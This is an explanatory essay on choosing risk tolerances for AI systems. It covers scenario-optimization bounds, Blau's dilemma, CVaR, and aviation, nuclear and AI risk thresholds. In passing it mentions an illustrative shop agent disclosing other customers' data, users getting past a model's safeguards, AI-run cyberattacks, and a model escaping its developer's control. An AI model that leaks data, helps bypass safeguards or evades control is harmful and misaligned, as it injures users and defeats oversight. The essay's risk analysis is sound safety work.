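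An average would still allow individual designs to stray far from k/N. Garatti and Campi, in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, prove that they rarely do. For k ≥ 1, both ends of the interval lie within

C · (√k · ln(1/β) + √k · ln k + 1)/N

of k/N, where C is a constant. If k stays fixed as the sample grows, the interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If k grows in step with N, it shrinks at a rate of ln(N)/√N, almost as fast as the error in an ordinary opinion poll. In samples of practical size the interval can be lopsided. With 2,000 cases, a complexity of 4 and β = 10⁻⁶, k/N is 0.2%, but the interval runs from 0 to 1.4%.

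The lower bound holds only if the problem is non-degenerate, meaning that the support constraints alone would give the same solution. The interval also applies only to new cases drawn from the sampled distribution. Covering shifted cases requires a different count, called adversarial complexity.

A subtler limit is that the confidence holds across all possible samples, not specifically across those with the complexity observed. Suppose a complexity of 4 turns up in fewer than one sample in a million for the shop's problem. The stated bound could then be false every time the complexity is 4, and the overall error rate would still be below 10⁻⁶. Garatti and Campi, in *On conditional risk assessments in scenario optimization*, prove that data alone cannot support a claim about the risk given the observed complexity. In slides titled *Data-driven optimization via the scenario approach*, they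 contrast a seller, who is content if one customer in a million is dissatisfied, with a buyer, who has one design and wants to know about that one. The buyer needs a prior, but a mild one about how the complexity is distributed is enough, and it doesn't have to describe how the cases themselves are distributed.

### What extra performance costs in risk

With a way to measure the risk of a finished design, the designer can compare several. Garatti and Campi generate them by relaxing the constraints. Each scenario gets a variable ξᵢ, which they call the regret, and the optimizer solves

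minimize c(x) + ρ · (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_N) subject to g(x, δᵢ) ≤ ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The design may now break the rule in a sampled case, but it incurs a penalty of ρ per unit of violation. A very large ρ brings back the original problem, which allows no violations. For the shop, a small ρ produces a filter that blocks fewer harmless replies but lets more disclosures through.

Lowering the penalty ρ can never make the cost c(x) worse. Suppose the best design under a lower penalty had less total regret than the best design under a higher one. The higher-penalty design could then be optimal only if its cost were low enough to offset its extra regret. Since regret adds less to the objective under the lower penalty, that design would also be the better choice there, which is a contradiction. The lower-penalty design therefore has at least as much total regret, and it can be optimal only if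 its cost is at least as good. The number of violated scenarios usually rises as ρ falls, though not always.

To find the risk of a relaxed design, the designer sets k to the number of scenarios the design violates plus the number it satisfies with no margin. Counting only the violated scenarios would underestimate the risk, because the optimizer pushes the design to the limits of the sampled constraints, and the design will violate some new scenarios whose limits are slightly tighter.

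Garatti and Campi apply this to a manufacturer with 50 workplaces that share two limited resources. The amount of each resource needed per unit of output fluctuates, and the manufacturer has 2,000 past records of it. A violation occurs when a plan requires more of a resource than is available. The plan that would have worked in every record produces 16.66 units and has a complexity of 4, which gives an interval of 0 to 1.4% for its risk. Garatti and Campi also solve the relaxed problem for 22 values of ρ and plot output and risk side by side. The manufacturer picks the plan with a complexity of 46, which produces 50% more than the first plan and has a risk interval of 0.9% to 4.7%.

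A manufacturer that had fixed ε at 1.4% would never have learned how much more it could produce by accepting more risk. The lower bound on the more productive plan's risk is 0.9%, but the two plans' intervals overlap, so they do not prove that this plan is riskier than the original.

The manufacturer may pick any point on the curve after seeing it, as long as the stated confidence covers all 22 intervals. If each interval fails with probability at most β, all 22 hold together with confidence 1 − 22β. This correction does not prevent people from accepting a higher ε because they have seen what they would gain. Part of the reason for fixing ε first was that people can agree on it before anyone has a stake in the result, and a manager who has just seen a 50% gain has a stake. It also matters who bears the risk. The manufacturer suffers its own shortages, but when the shop loosens its filter,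 the shop benefits and other people's data leaks.

### Designs that are not convex

The approach so far relies on convexity, either directly or by requiring non-degeneracy, which is a mild condition for convex problems but a very restrictive one for others. Without convexity, the number of support constraints can exceed the number of variables and may have no useful limit, so the designer has no general way to calculate a sufficient N beforehand. This is a stronger reason for waiting than the hope of a tighter bound.

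Campi and colleagues replaced the support constraints with a support sub-sample, which is any subset of the scenarios that leads to the same decision as the full set. A designer can find one by removing scenarios one at a time and putting back any whose removal changes the decision. A sub-sample that is larger than necessary gives a valid but weaker bound. With 1,000 scenarios, β = 10⁻⁶ and a sub-sample of six, their formula bounds the violation probability at 5.4%.

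Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, obtained much tighter bounds by assuming slightly more about how the designer reaches a decision. They require that the order of the scenarios not matter, that adding scenarios the decision already handles leave it unchanged, and that adding one it does not handle change it. Exact optimization meets these conditions, whether or not the problem is convex. For the case with six scenarios out of 1,000, their formula bounds the risk at about 3.1% instead of 5.4%. In 500 simulations of a non-convex problem, each with 400 scenarios, the complexity ranged from 1 to 9 and the true risk was always below the bound.

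Without non-degeneracy, the lower bound on the risk no longer holds, so the designer has only an upper bound. The a priori formula can also fail, even when the complexity has a known maximum. Garatti and Campi construct a problem whose complexity never exceeds two, but in which half of all samples of two scenarios lead to a solution that violates the constraint in every new case.

Constraint relaxation also works for non-convex problems. In *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*, Garatti and Campi prove an upper bound on the risk that needs no assumption about the shape of the cost, the constraints or the distribution, only that a solution exists. They recommend choosing ρ by trying a grid of values and comparing cost with risk, as in the factory example.

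Counting can be slow, though, because finding a support sub-sample may mean solving the problem once for every scenario, and even a single non-convex problem can take a long time. A designer who can get fresh cases might prefer to freeze the design and test it. In their slides, Garatti and Campi call holding data back for testing a waste of information and say that validation is unnecessary in their setting. That is persuasive when data are scarce and the optimizer is fast. In the shop's case, 1,375 new conversations without a disclosure would establish the 1% tolerance without re-solving the problem, regardless of how the filter was tuned.

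### Learning the sample size from repeated designs

Some design problems recur in nearly the same form, as when a robot replans its path every few seconds or a shop retunes its filter every week. In *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, Berger and Jungers (2025) use the earlier rounds to learn how many scenarios the next one needs. They keep the tolerance fixed and try to use no more data or caution than that tolerance requires.

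After each round, their algorithm records the sample size and the violation probability of the resulting design, then fits a curve with a single parameter θ to these records. The curve gives the distribution of the violation probability for any sample size, including sizes the algorithm hasn't tried. The parameter θ replaces the complexity, so the algorithm doesn't need to count support constraints. It then picks the smallest sample size N for which, according to the fitted curve, the violation probability is likely enough to be below ε.

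Berger and Jungers prove that, if every sample leads to the same complexity d, θ converges to d and the sample size settles within one sample of the best possible value. In experiments, they planned paths around randomly placed obstacles, a non-convex problem with 200 variables, using a tolerance of 10% and β = 10%. The designs met the tolerance at least 90% of the time, including when the obstacles' distribution changed gradually and the algorithm gave recent rounds more weight. In a test with 400 variables and a complexity that varied widely from sample to sample, the designs met the tolerance less than 90% of the time. They say they have not yet found a way to detect such problems.

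The algorithm also requires the violation probability of each design it has produced. If no formula gives it, someone has to estimate it from extra samples. Berger and Jungers used 10,000 per design in the 400-variable tests. That makes sense when samples are easy to get and optimization is slow. The shop has the reverse situation, because its cases come from real customers and its filter has only ten settings.

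### Blau's dilemma

Decision analysts object to chance constraints on more basic grounds. They hold that a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value, counting the harm from anything that goes wrong. Free information can't hurt such a person, because they can always ignore it. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which a chance constraint breaks this principle by giving information a negative value and making perfect information worse than a partial sample.

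A small example reproduces the negative value. A cheap design is worth 1 and fails with probability 5%, while a safe design is worth 0 and never fails. With ε = 5%, the cheap design is acceptable, so the designer picks it and gets 1. Now a free test of the cheap design becomes available. It gives a bad result 10% of the time, and after a bad result the design fails half the time. Those failures account for the whole 5%, so the cheap design never fails after a good result.

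If the designer must meet ε after each test result, a bad result rules out the cheap design, because its violation probability is then 50% and the limit is 5%. The designer therefore uses the safe design 10% of the time, which lowers the expected value from 1 to 0.9, so a designer who wants the higher value should refuse the test.

The effect disappears if ε applies on average over the test results. The designer may then use the cheap design whatever the test shows, since it fails in 5% of cases overall, and the expected value stays at 1. But the designer would sometimes be going ahead with a design known to have an even chance of failing. Most people would find that hard to defend after a failure, and a regulator might not allow it.

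The calculation goes wrong because the value of 1 leaves out the harm from a failure. It therefore gives the test no credit for reducing the failure rate from 5% to zero. Suppose each failure does 10 units of harm. Without the test, the cheap design has an expected value of 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. With the test, the designer switches to the safe design after a bad result, which raises the expected value to 0.9, so the test is worth 0.4. If a failure does less than 2 units of harm, the cheap design remains the better choice even after a bad result, and the test is worth nothing. The test never lowers the expected value, however much harm a failure does.

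In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) defended chance-constrained programming, which they had invented. They described the dilemma as one Blau believed he had found, and complained that he had only sketched his wider philosophical objections. In 1985, Jagannathan recast the chance-constrained problem as one of maximizing utility, in which information no longer had negative value. LaValle, in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, answered that the recast problem was not equivalent to the original, so it did not refute Blau. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, used another numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

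LaValle's point seems right. Anyone who fixes the problem by adding a penalty for failure is no longer using a pure chance constraint. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) goes further and calls the technique "seriously deficient" as a way to model decisions. It compares chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse, which includes the cost of correcting a bad outcome, and argues that moving from one to the other loses much of the practical usefulness.

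The dilemma is less damaging to someone who sets ε as a rule for others. A regulator may not know how bad a failure would be, or may not trust the designer's estimate, and a limit on frequency is easier to check. The regulator must still specify whether the limit applies before or after testing. A rule that applies only to what the developer knows at deployment gives the developer a reason not to investigate the risk.

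### Equal tolerances, unequal harm

A tolerance also limits how often violations happen, regardless of how bad each one is. Relaxation partly avoids this, because the penalty weighted by ρ grows with the size of each violation. In the factory example, the regret was the square of the shortfall, so a large shortage added much more regret than several small ones. But the final risk interval covers only how often shortages happen. Garatti and Campi's bounds for relaxed non-convex designs can also show how far below its limit a design usually stays, but not how far it exceeds the limit when it fails.

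Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures both. It is the mean loss in the worst fraction of cases, where the designer chooses the fraction. To estimate it at 5% from 1,000 equally likely cases, the designer averages the 50 largest losses.

Suppose two agents each disclose another customer's data in 1% of conversations, so both meet a tolerance of 1%. Agent A reveals only a first name, and the shop puts the harm at $10. Agent B usually does the same, but one in ten of its disclosures contains full card details, and the shop puts the harm of each of those at $10,000.

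| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | 1% | 1% |
| CVaR, worst 1% of conversations | $10 | $1,009 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of conversations | $2 | $201.80 |

A limit on CVaR can also replace a chance constraint. If the mean of the score g over the worst fraction ε of cases is zero or less, the violation probability cannot exceed ε, because otherwise every score in that fraction, and therefore the mean, would be above zero. The CVaR limit is stricter than the chance constraint because the cases in the worst fraction that satisfy the rule must do so with enough margin to offset any that violate it.

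Designers can minimize CVaR over sampled scenarios, a method that Garatti and Campi's (2024) non-convex theory covers, according to their paper. But a sample can miss rare harm. Agent B leaks card details in 0.1% of conversations, so a test of 1,000 independent conversations has a 37% chance of containing no leak. If the test contains no leak, the estimated CVaR would be about the same for both agents.

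To use CVaR, the shop must also decide how much worse a leaked card number is than a leaked name, and what average loss it will accept in the worst cases. Engineers and regulators have often preferred to count violations, partly because some harms are hard to quantify. But counting violations equally also assigns weights to harms, and for agent B it gives a leaked card number the same weight as a leaked first name.

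## Derive the tolerance from the harm society accepts

The first two views leave the choice of ε to whoever designs or approves the system. In the third view, society decides how much harm it will accept in a year, usually through a regulator, and the designer converts that limit into a probability per use. Aviation and nuclear regulators have reasoned this way for decades, and several groups now want AI developers to do the same.

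### From harm per year to a probability per use

Let n be the number of uses per year, ε the violation probability per use, and h the chance that a violation causes serious harm. The expected number of serious harms per year is nεh. If society accepts at most L of them, then

ε ≤ L/(nh)

The shop's agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, or 365,000 a year. Suppose 1% of disclosures lead to serious fraud and people will accept one such fraud every ten years, so L = 0.1. Then ε can be at most 0.1/(365,000 × 0.01), or one disclosure in 36,500 tasks. The shop's earlier 1% tolerance would allow 3,650 disclosures a year, which would lead to an average of 36.5 frauds.

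If a model is used a billion times a year (n = 10⁹), a violation has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm (h = 10⁻⁶), and the limit is 10⁻⁴ expected serious harms a year, then the tolerance is 10⁻⁴/(10⁹ × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁷. That allows 100 violations a year on average, which together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm. The chance of at least one harm cannot exceed the expected number of harms, so it is at most 1 in 10,000 even if the uses are not independent.

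The tolerance ε depends on how many people use the system. If use grows tenfold, ε must fall tenfold to keep the total harm the same, so a developer has to revise ε as use changes.

It also depends on who gets the violations, because h is an average over all of them. Suppose 99 of the 100 violations go to curious users who do nothing with the answer, and one goes to somebody with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious harm. Then h is one in a million. A new filter that stops only the curious users cuts ε from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ but prevents no harm, because h rises by the same factor of 100.

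### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The best-known precedent is the limit for failures that would destroy an airliner. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft manufacturers, bases the allowed probability of a failure on its severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less |
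| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, and British regulators reached it in three steps:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶.
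2. They estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused roughly 10% of those accidents, which left 10⁻⁷ for all system failures together.
3. Adding up every hazard to check it against 10⁻⁷ was impractical. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁹.

The second step was a rough estimate, and the third was a convenient assumption. The FAA has kept the resulting numbers because aircraft designed to meet them and its other rules have proved acceptably safe in service. Millions of flights have therefore tested the Concorde assumptions, but nobody has tested the corresponding assumptions for AI in a comparable way.

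Even so, the FAA doesn't accept the number by itself. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, with very narrow exceptions, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In one FAA example, two failures that would be catastrophic together have a combined probability of 10⁻⁹, but the design still doesn't comply. One of them can go undetected for many flights, and the probability that it is present is 0.4%, above a separate 0.1% limit for hidden failures. An AI developer who meets a harm limit only by assuming a tiny h is in a similar position, because most of the safety depends on one factor that nobody monitors.

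The FAA is equally careful about the exposure unit. If a failure matters only during landing, the FAA wants its probability calculated for that phase, not averaged over the whole flight. By that standard, if the shop's agent can move money only when it handles a refund, the shop should calculate the risk per refund, not per message.

### Nuclear safety goals as a share of existing risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals started instead from the risks that people near a nuclear plant already faced. The plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of sudden death from other accidents, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer from other causes. Where accidents kill one resident in 2,000 each year, the goal allows the plant to add an annual risk of sudden death of one in two million.

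The exposure unit is a year of living near the plant. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the regulator considers people within one mile for individual risk and people within 50 miles for population risk, and that it also compared nuclear power with coal, the main competing source of electricity.

The Commission chose the 0.1% figure after taking comments from the public and from industry, rather than deriving it from a theory of acceptable risk. Many in the industry had asked for 1%. A tolerance calculated from the goal depends on that choice, and would have been ten times looser with a goal of 1%.

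A plant operator cannot measure deaths from accidents that have never happened, so regulators also limit earlier events that could lead to those deaths. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects limits from many industries, lists US figures of 10⁻⁴ a year for damage to a reactor's core and 10⁻⁵ a year for a large release of radioactive material. Like the core-damage figure, a violation probability for an AI system limits an event that can lead to harm, and someone has to estimate how often a violation causes harm.

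The post also notes that people still cite absolute versions of the US goals based on 1980s death rates. A limit defined as a share of background risk should change when that risk changes, but someone has to update the absolute figure.

### The UK limits and the duty below them

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first published its document on the tolerability of nuclear risk in February 1988 because it believed the public should have an accurate account of industrial risks and how industry controls them. The 1992 version set out three regions of risk, which HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* still uses for sites that hold dangerous substances. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry.

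For the nuclear industry, Koessler and colleagues give these boundaries for a member of the public's risk of death:

- Above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, the risk is unacceptable.
- Below 10⁻⁶ per plant-year, it is broadly acceptable.
- In between, it is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator has to keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

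Meeting a limit is usually enough, but under ALARP a system in the middle region must also reduce its risk further unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the shop could prevent $20,000 of fraud a year by spending $50,000 on extra checks. Under the trade-off in the second view, it would skip the checks. Under ALARP it would probably have to pay for them, since a ratio of 2.5 to 1 is hardly grossly disproportionate. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues call the test vague and say that it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. The first complaint is fair, because a designer can't calculate an ε from the word "grossly".

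HSE's 10⁻⁴ can't go straight into the formula as L, because it limits the risk to one person, whereas L counts harms to everyone. Suppose the model with a billion uses a year has a million users, who each use it 1,000 times and bear the harm themselves. For one user, n is 1,000, so an individual limit of 10⁻⁴ allows ε = 10⁻⁴/(1,000 × 10⁻⁶), or 10%. At that tolerance, the model would seriously harm about 100 users a year. A limit of 10⁻⁴ for all users together gives a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, as before, which is a million times lower.

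Many regulators therefore set a separate limit on accidents that kill several people at once. One survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year across industries and countries. Some rules deliberately reduce the acceptable frequency faster than the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear rule allows accidents with 10 deaths at a rate of 10⁻⁵ a year, but accidents with 100 deaths must be 100 times rarer, at 10⁻⁷ a year.

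Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators attempted one by taking the ratio of benefit to deaths in aviation, with airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying it to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit if much of that benefit comes from scientific advances the developer isn't paid for. The precedents show that a society can regulate from a stated limit on harm, but they don't provide a particular number for an AI regulator to copy.

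### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI propose limits of this kind for the most capable AI systems. Their risk thresholds limit the probability of a harm of a given severity. For example, a system might not be allowed to add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

A developer can use the threshold directly, by estimating the risk of a release and comparing the two. Or the developer can use it to choose capability thresholds, the levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. For this they would

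1. state the acceptable risk, such as a yearly probability of a given number of deaths;
2. map the paths by which a model could contribute to that harm, for instance by helping a terrorist group plan, build and release a biological weapon; and
3. find the level of ability at which the estimated risk along those paths would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

Deriving the tolerance from accepted harm puts different dangers on the same scale. A developer who sets one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology without estimating harm may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other. Stating the limit on harm in advance also protects it from commercial pressure, as fixing ε first does. And a regulator who sets only that limit leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

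But a company that cannot change the limit may instead underestimate the risk, since it has a strong incentive to do so and the subject is uncertain enough to allow it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors to judge separate steps. An assessor who sees only the step from "has a plan" to "has the materials" can't easily adjust the final estimate.

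They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because risk estimates are still too unreliable for the calculation to decide anything by itself.

### Linking the limit to things a developer can measure

An annual risk of catastrophe can't be measured directly, so *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) translates it into pairs of measurable thresholds. A key risk indicator tracks how dangerous the model could be, for example through its score on a set of hacking tasks, and a key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator has to reach a matching one. If the developer can't achieve that, development stops until they can.

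In one fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, must protect it at a specified security level to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Any two of the model's capability, the security level and the tolerated risk determine the third. A developer with a more capable model must therefore either improve its security or admit that it tolerates a higher risk of harm.

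Some of the control indicators are closely related to a violation probability. One suggested indicator is the number of interactions per month in which a user gets past the model's safeguards, which is nε when n is the number of interactions in a month. An increase in the model's ability raises h, and the formula gives how far ε must fall to compensate. If a new model makes each successful bypass ten times as likely to cause serious harm, its safeguards can let through only a tenth as many.

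Campos and colleagues also treat the tolerance as a budget. A developer who expects large benefits from better coding ability might allocate most of the permitted risk to cyberattacks and leave less for everything else. The Concorde regulators also divided a total risk, 10⁻⁷, but gave each of 100 failure conditions an equal share. Several developers under one public limit would have to divide it among themselves too, or each would use the whole budget.

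For now, the link between a test score and a harm comes mostly from experts. Campos and colleagues describe a survey that asks specialists which tasks a model would have to perform to raise by ten percentage points a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company. They acknowledge that such links are difficult to make with current methods.

They also misread the aviation precedent. The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to each failure condition separately, but they present it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, or one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. An aircraft with 100 conditions at the limit would have a catastrophe every 1,142 years of continuous flying, on average. The FAA also says its values are not accident-rate goals. An AI regulator who adopted 10⁻⁹ as a limit on total harm would be setting a limit a hundred times stricter than the one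 in the Concorde calculation.

### Estimating h with a Bayesian network

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) try to improve the step in the calculation from a model's behaviour to a harm. They object to cyber thresholds that treat a model as dangerous above some level of ability and safe below it. They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another.

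A network with two nodes is enough to show how it works, with invented numbers. Suppose that a violation is a phishing message the model should have refused to write, and that the harm is a victim losing money. The first node is whether the message is as good as an expert's. The second is whether the victim pays, with a probability of 1% for an expert-quality message and 0.1% for any other. An expert guesses that 20% of the messages reach expert quality. Then

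h = 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%

Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting an expert's opinion as if it were a small set of data. If this guess counts as ten messages, two of them are expert quality. Testers then collect 40 messages from the model and find that 28 are expert quality. Together that makes 30 out of 50, or 60%, so h becomes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.1% = 0.64%, and the tolerance for this violation has to fall by more than half.

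A real network would have many more nodes, including ones for attackers' skill and their targets' defences. One advantage of such a network is that anyone who disagrees with the result can find the probability they dispute. Researchers have used these networks for accidents that are too rare to supply much data, such as ship collisions and chains of failures in chemical plants.

The estimates also need constant revision. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations within a month in early 2025. By November, Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Anyone who had estimated h at the start of 2025 on the assumption that serious attacks need skilled people would have needed to raise it by the end of the year.

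The network is limited by the information in its inputs. Jackson and colleagues warn that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts disagree, and that security companies' reports may exaggerate the threats their products address. Practical versions of the network often reduce each step to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. Jackson and colleagues propose no single threshold, and they say that society has to decide which risks are intolerable because statistics can't settle the question.

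### Limits on the risk of extinction

If small numbers of deaths justify limits of one in a million, the limit for human extinction should presumably be far stricter. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that tolerance for extinction should be much lower than for the collapse of a skyscraper, because everyone's life is at stake and there is no second chance. Its tables include US structural standards, whose target for the yearly probability of sudden failure with widespread damage is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for an ordinary home or office and 10⁻⁷ for a hospital. It also mentions the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper for which a 1 in 16 yearly chance of collapse was unacceptable.

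The comparison is a persuasive argument against accepting a risk of several percent. It is less clear how far the limit on extinction risk should be below the limit for a building. An extinction risk of 10⁻⁷ a year puts each person in no more danger than a hospital patient faces from building collapse at the target rate. Any argument for a lower limit has to rest on the total number of deaths, and the limit then depends on what we hold constant.

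If a building has a 10⁻⁷ chance of collapsing each year and a collapse would kill 1,000 people, it causes 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year. With eight billion people, an extinction risk of about 10⁻¹⁴ a year causes the same number. But a country tolerates this risk from many buildings at once. A million of them would cause 100 expected deaths a year, equivalent to an extinction risk of about 10⁻⁸ a year. Extending the Dutch nuclear rule to eight billion deaths, far beyond anything it was written for, gives about 10⁻²³ a year. These figures exclude the future generations who would never exist.

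The main disagreement is over the benefits. The post says that we face no looming existential threat that only superintelligence could avert. Someone who believes that advanced AI would prevent other catastrophes could accept a higher risk from it, because people would also die if we refused the technology. Koessler and colleagues likewise hold that a regulator can set a looser limit when the benefits are larger. This problem rarely arises for building codes, because buildings aren't expected to prevent catastrophes such as pandemics.

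The post opposes regulation that would invite "fake low probabilities" and puts abundant caution ahead of precise estimates. This amounts to an argument for refusing the risk until the case for safety is overwhelming. The post doesn't ask developers to prove a figure like 10⁻¹⁴, and it supplies no usable ε.

### The guesses in the calculation

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows h. The developer can count n and try to measure ε by testing, but h depends on who receives the forbidden output, what they want, what else they need and who might stop them. Koessler and colleagues say h is hard to estimate because there have been few past incidents, people poorly understand why AI systems fail, and information is split between companies that know their models and governments that know about the attackers.

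An error in h passes straight through to the tolerance. For a billion uses and a limit of 10⁻⁴ harms a year:

| Chance that a violation causes serious harm (h) | Largest tolerance (ε) | Violations allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |

If h is a hundred times larger than the developer thought, ε must be a hundred times smaller. By the zero-failure formula with β = 10⁻⁶, verifying the tolerance in the first row takes about 1.4 million trials without a failure. Verifying the one in the last row takes about 14 billion, which is more than a decade of use.

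Using the middle estimate of h is unsafe. Suppose experts consider the three values of h equally likely. The middle value gives a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. But expected harm depends on the average of the three values, which is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ because the largest one dominates it. The average gives a tolerance of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is 34 times stricter. A developer who uses a best guess for h will therefore tend to set ε too high, even if the guess is unbiased on a logarithmic scale.

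Proponents answer that the decision still depends on a number even if nobody writes it down. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post from SaferAI, the organization behind the framework by Campos and colleagues, gives the example of two people arguing about whether a set of safeguards is sufficient. One fears a scenario that would kill more than a million people. The other puts its probability at about 5% and, when asked, considers that acceptable. They disagreed about the safeguards because they disagreed about how likely the scenario was and how much risk to accept.

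Running the formula backwards exposes such an assumption. Suppose a developer releases a model with a billion uses a year and a measured violation probability of 10⁻⁴, and says that the release stays within a limit of 10⁻⁴ serious harms a year. This is true only if h is at most 10⁻⁹. Even if the developer never thought about h, outsiders can now ask whether it is plausible that at most one violation in a billion would cause serious harm.

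This reply works against anyone who thinks that avoiding numbers avoids the judgement, but it doesn't show that the numbers are good enough to regulate with. A developer who releases a system has found some combination of risk and benefit acceptable, and many different values of h and L are consistent with that decision. Writing down specific values lets others challenge them, but it can also give a guess more authority than it deserves.

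SaferAI's post cites nuclear power, where the first risk estimates were also poor but improved once experts had to publish and defend their methods. That is a good reason to start making estimates, but a weaker reason to depend on them now, because an attacker may change their behaviour to defeat the people making the estimates, and a pump in a nuclear plant doesn't.

The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability limits because evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to calculate their probability. Instead, it requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations for that equipment.

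## Use capability thresholds and safety cases instead of a probability

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly treat catastrophic risk the way the FAA treats evacuation equipment. They can't calculate how often people will use a model to attempt mass murder, or how often a model will escape its developer's control, so they set no limit on the probability of either. They decide in advance which abilities are dangerous enough to require safeguards, test what the model can do, and add safeguards once it has one of those abilities.

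One reason for this practice is that plausible guesses for h, the chance that a violation causes serious harm, can lead to tolerances 10,000 times apart. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, notes that nuclear engineers can often start from how often components have failed. For frontier AI, most risk estimates are qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from asking experts. Someone who reads a limit of 10⁻⁷ may assume it is based on failure records and trust the system more than the evidence justifies.

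Testers can observe a model's abilities directly. If a model cannot help a novice make a known pathogen, even when experts try hard to elicit that help, the developer doesn't need to know how many people want to make one. Critics can repeat the test, but nobody can rerun history to check an estimate of h. The developer can also commit to safeguards before anyone has built a model that needs them.

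### From a threat to a safeguard

Developers get from a feared event to a safeguard in roughly five steps:

1. They describe the threat. Analysts start from a disaster, such as a chemical attack, and work back through what the attacker would need. Or they start from a model's abilities and ask what someone could do with them.
2. They look for an ability that most attackers lack and that a model might supply. A written description of that ability becomes the capability threshold.
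3. They choose tests that stand in for the ability, since nobody can let a model help with a real attack, and decide which scores would count as a warning.
4. They run the tests, add other evidence such as expert reviews, and judge whether the model has reached the threshold.
5. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they hold the model back.

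Step 4 is harder than it looks because tests can miss abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may bring out more later. A lower bound can't rule out an ability, so OpenAI adds a margin and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not exclude the possibility, even without direct evidence. This errs on the side of safety, but it also makes the outcome depend on how much doubt the company will accept, and that tolerance works like an unstated β.

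### Three labs' thresholds

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

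It reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which people had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific project with the model's help. Of the 16 participants whose project involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were.

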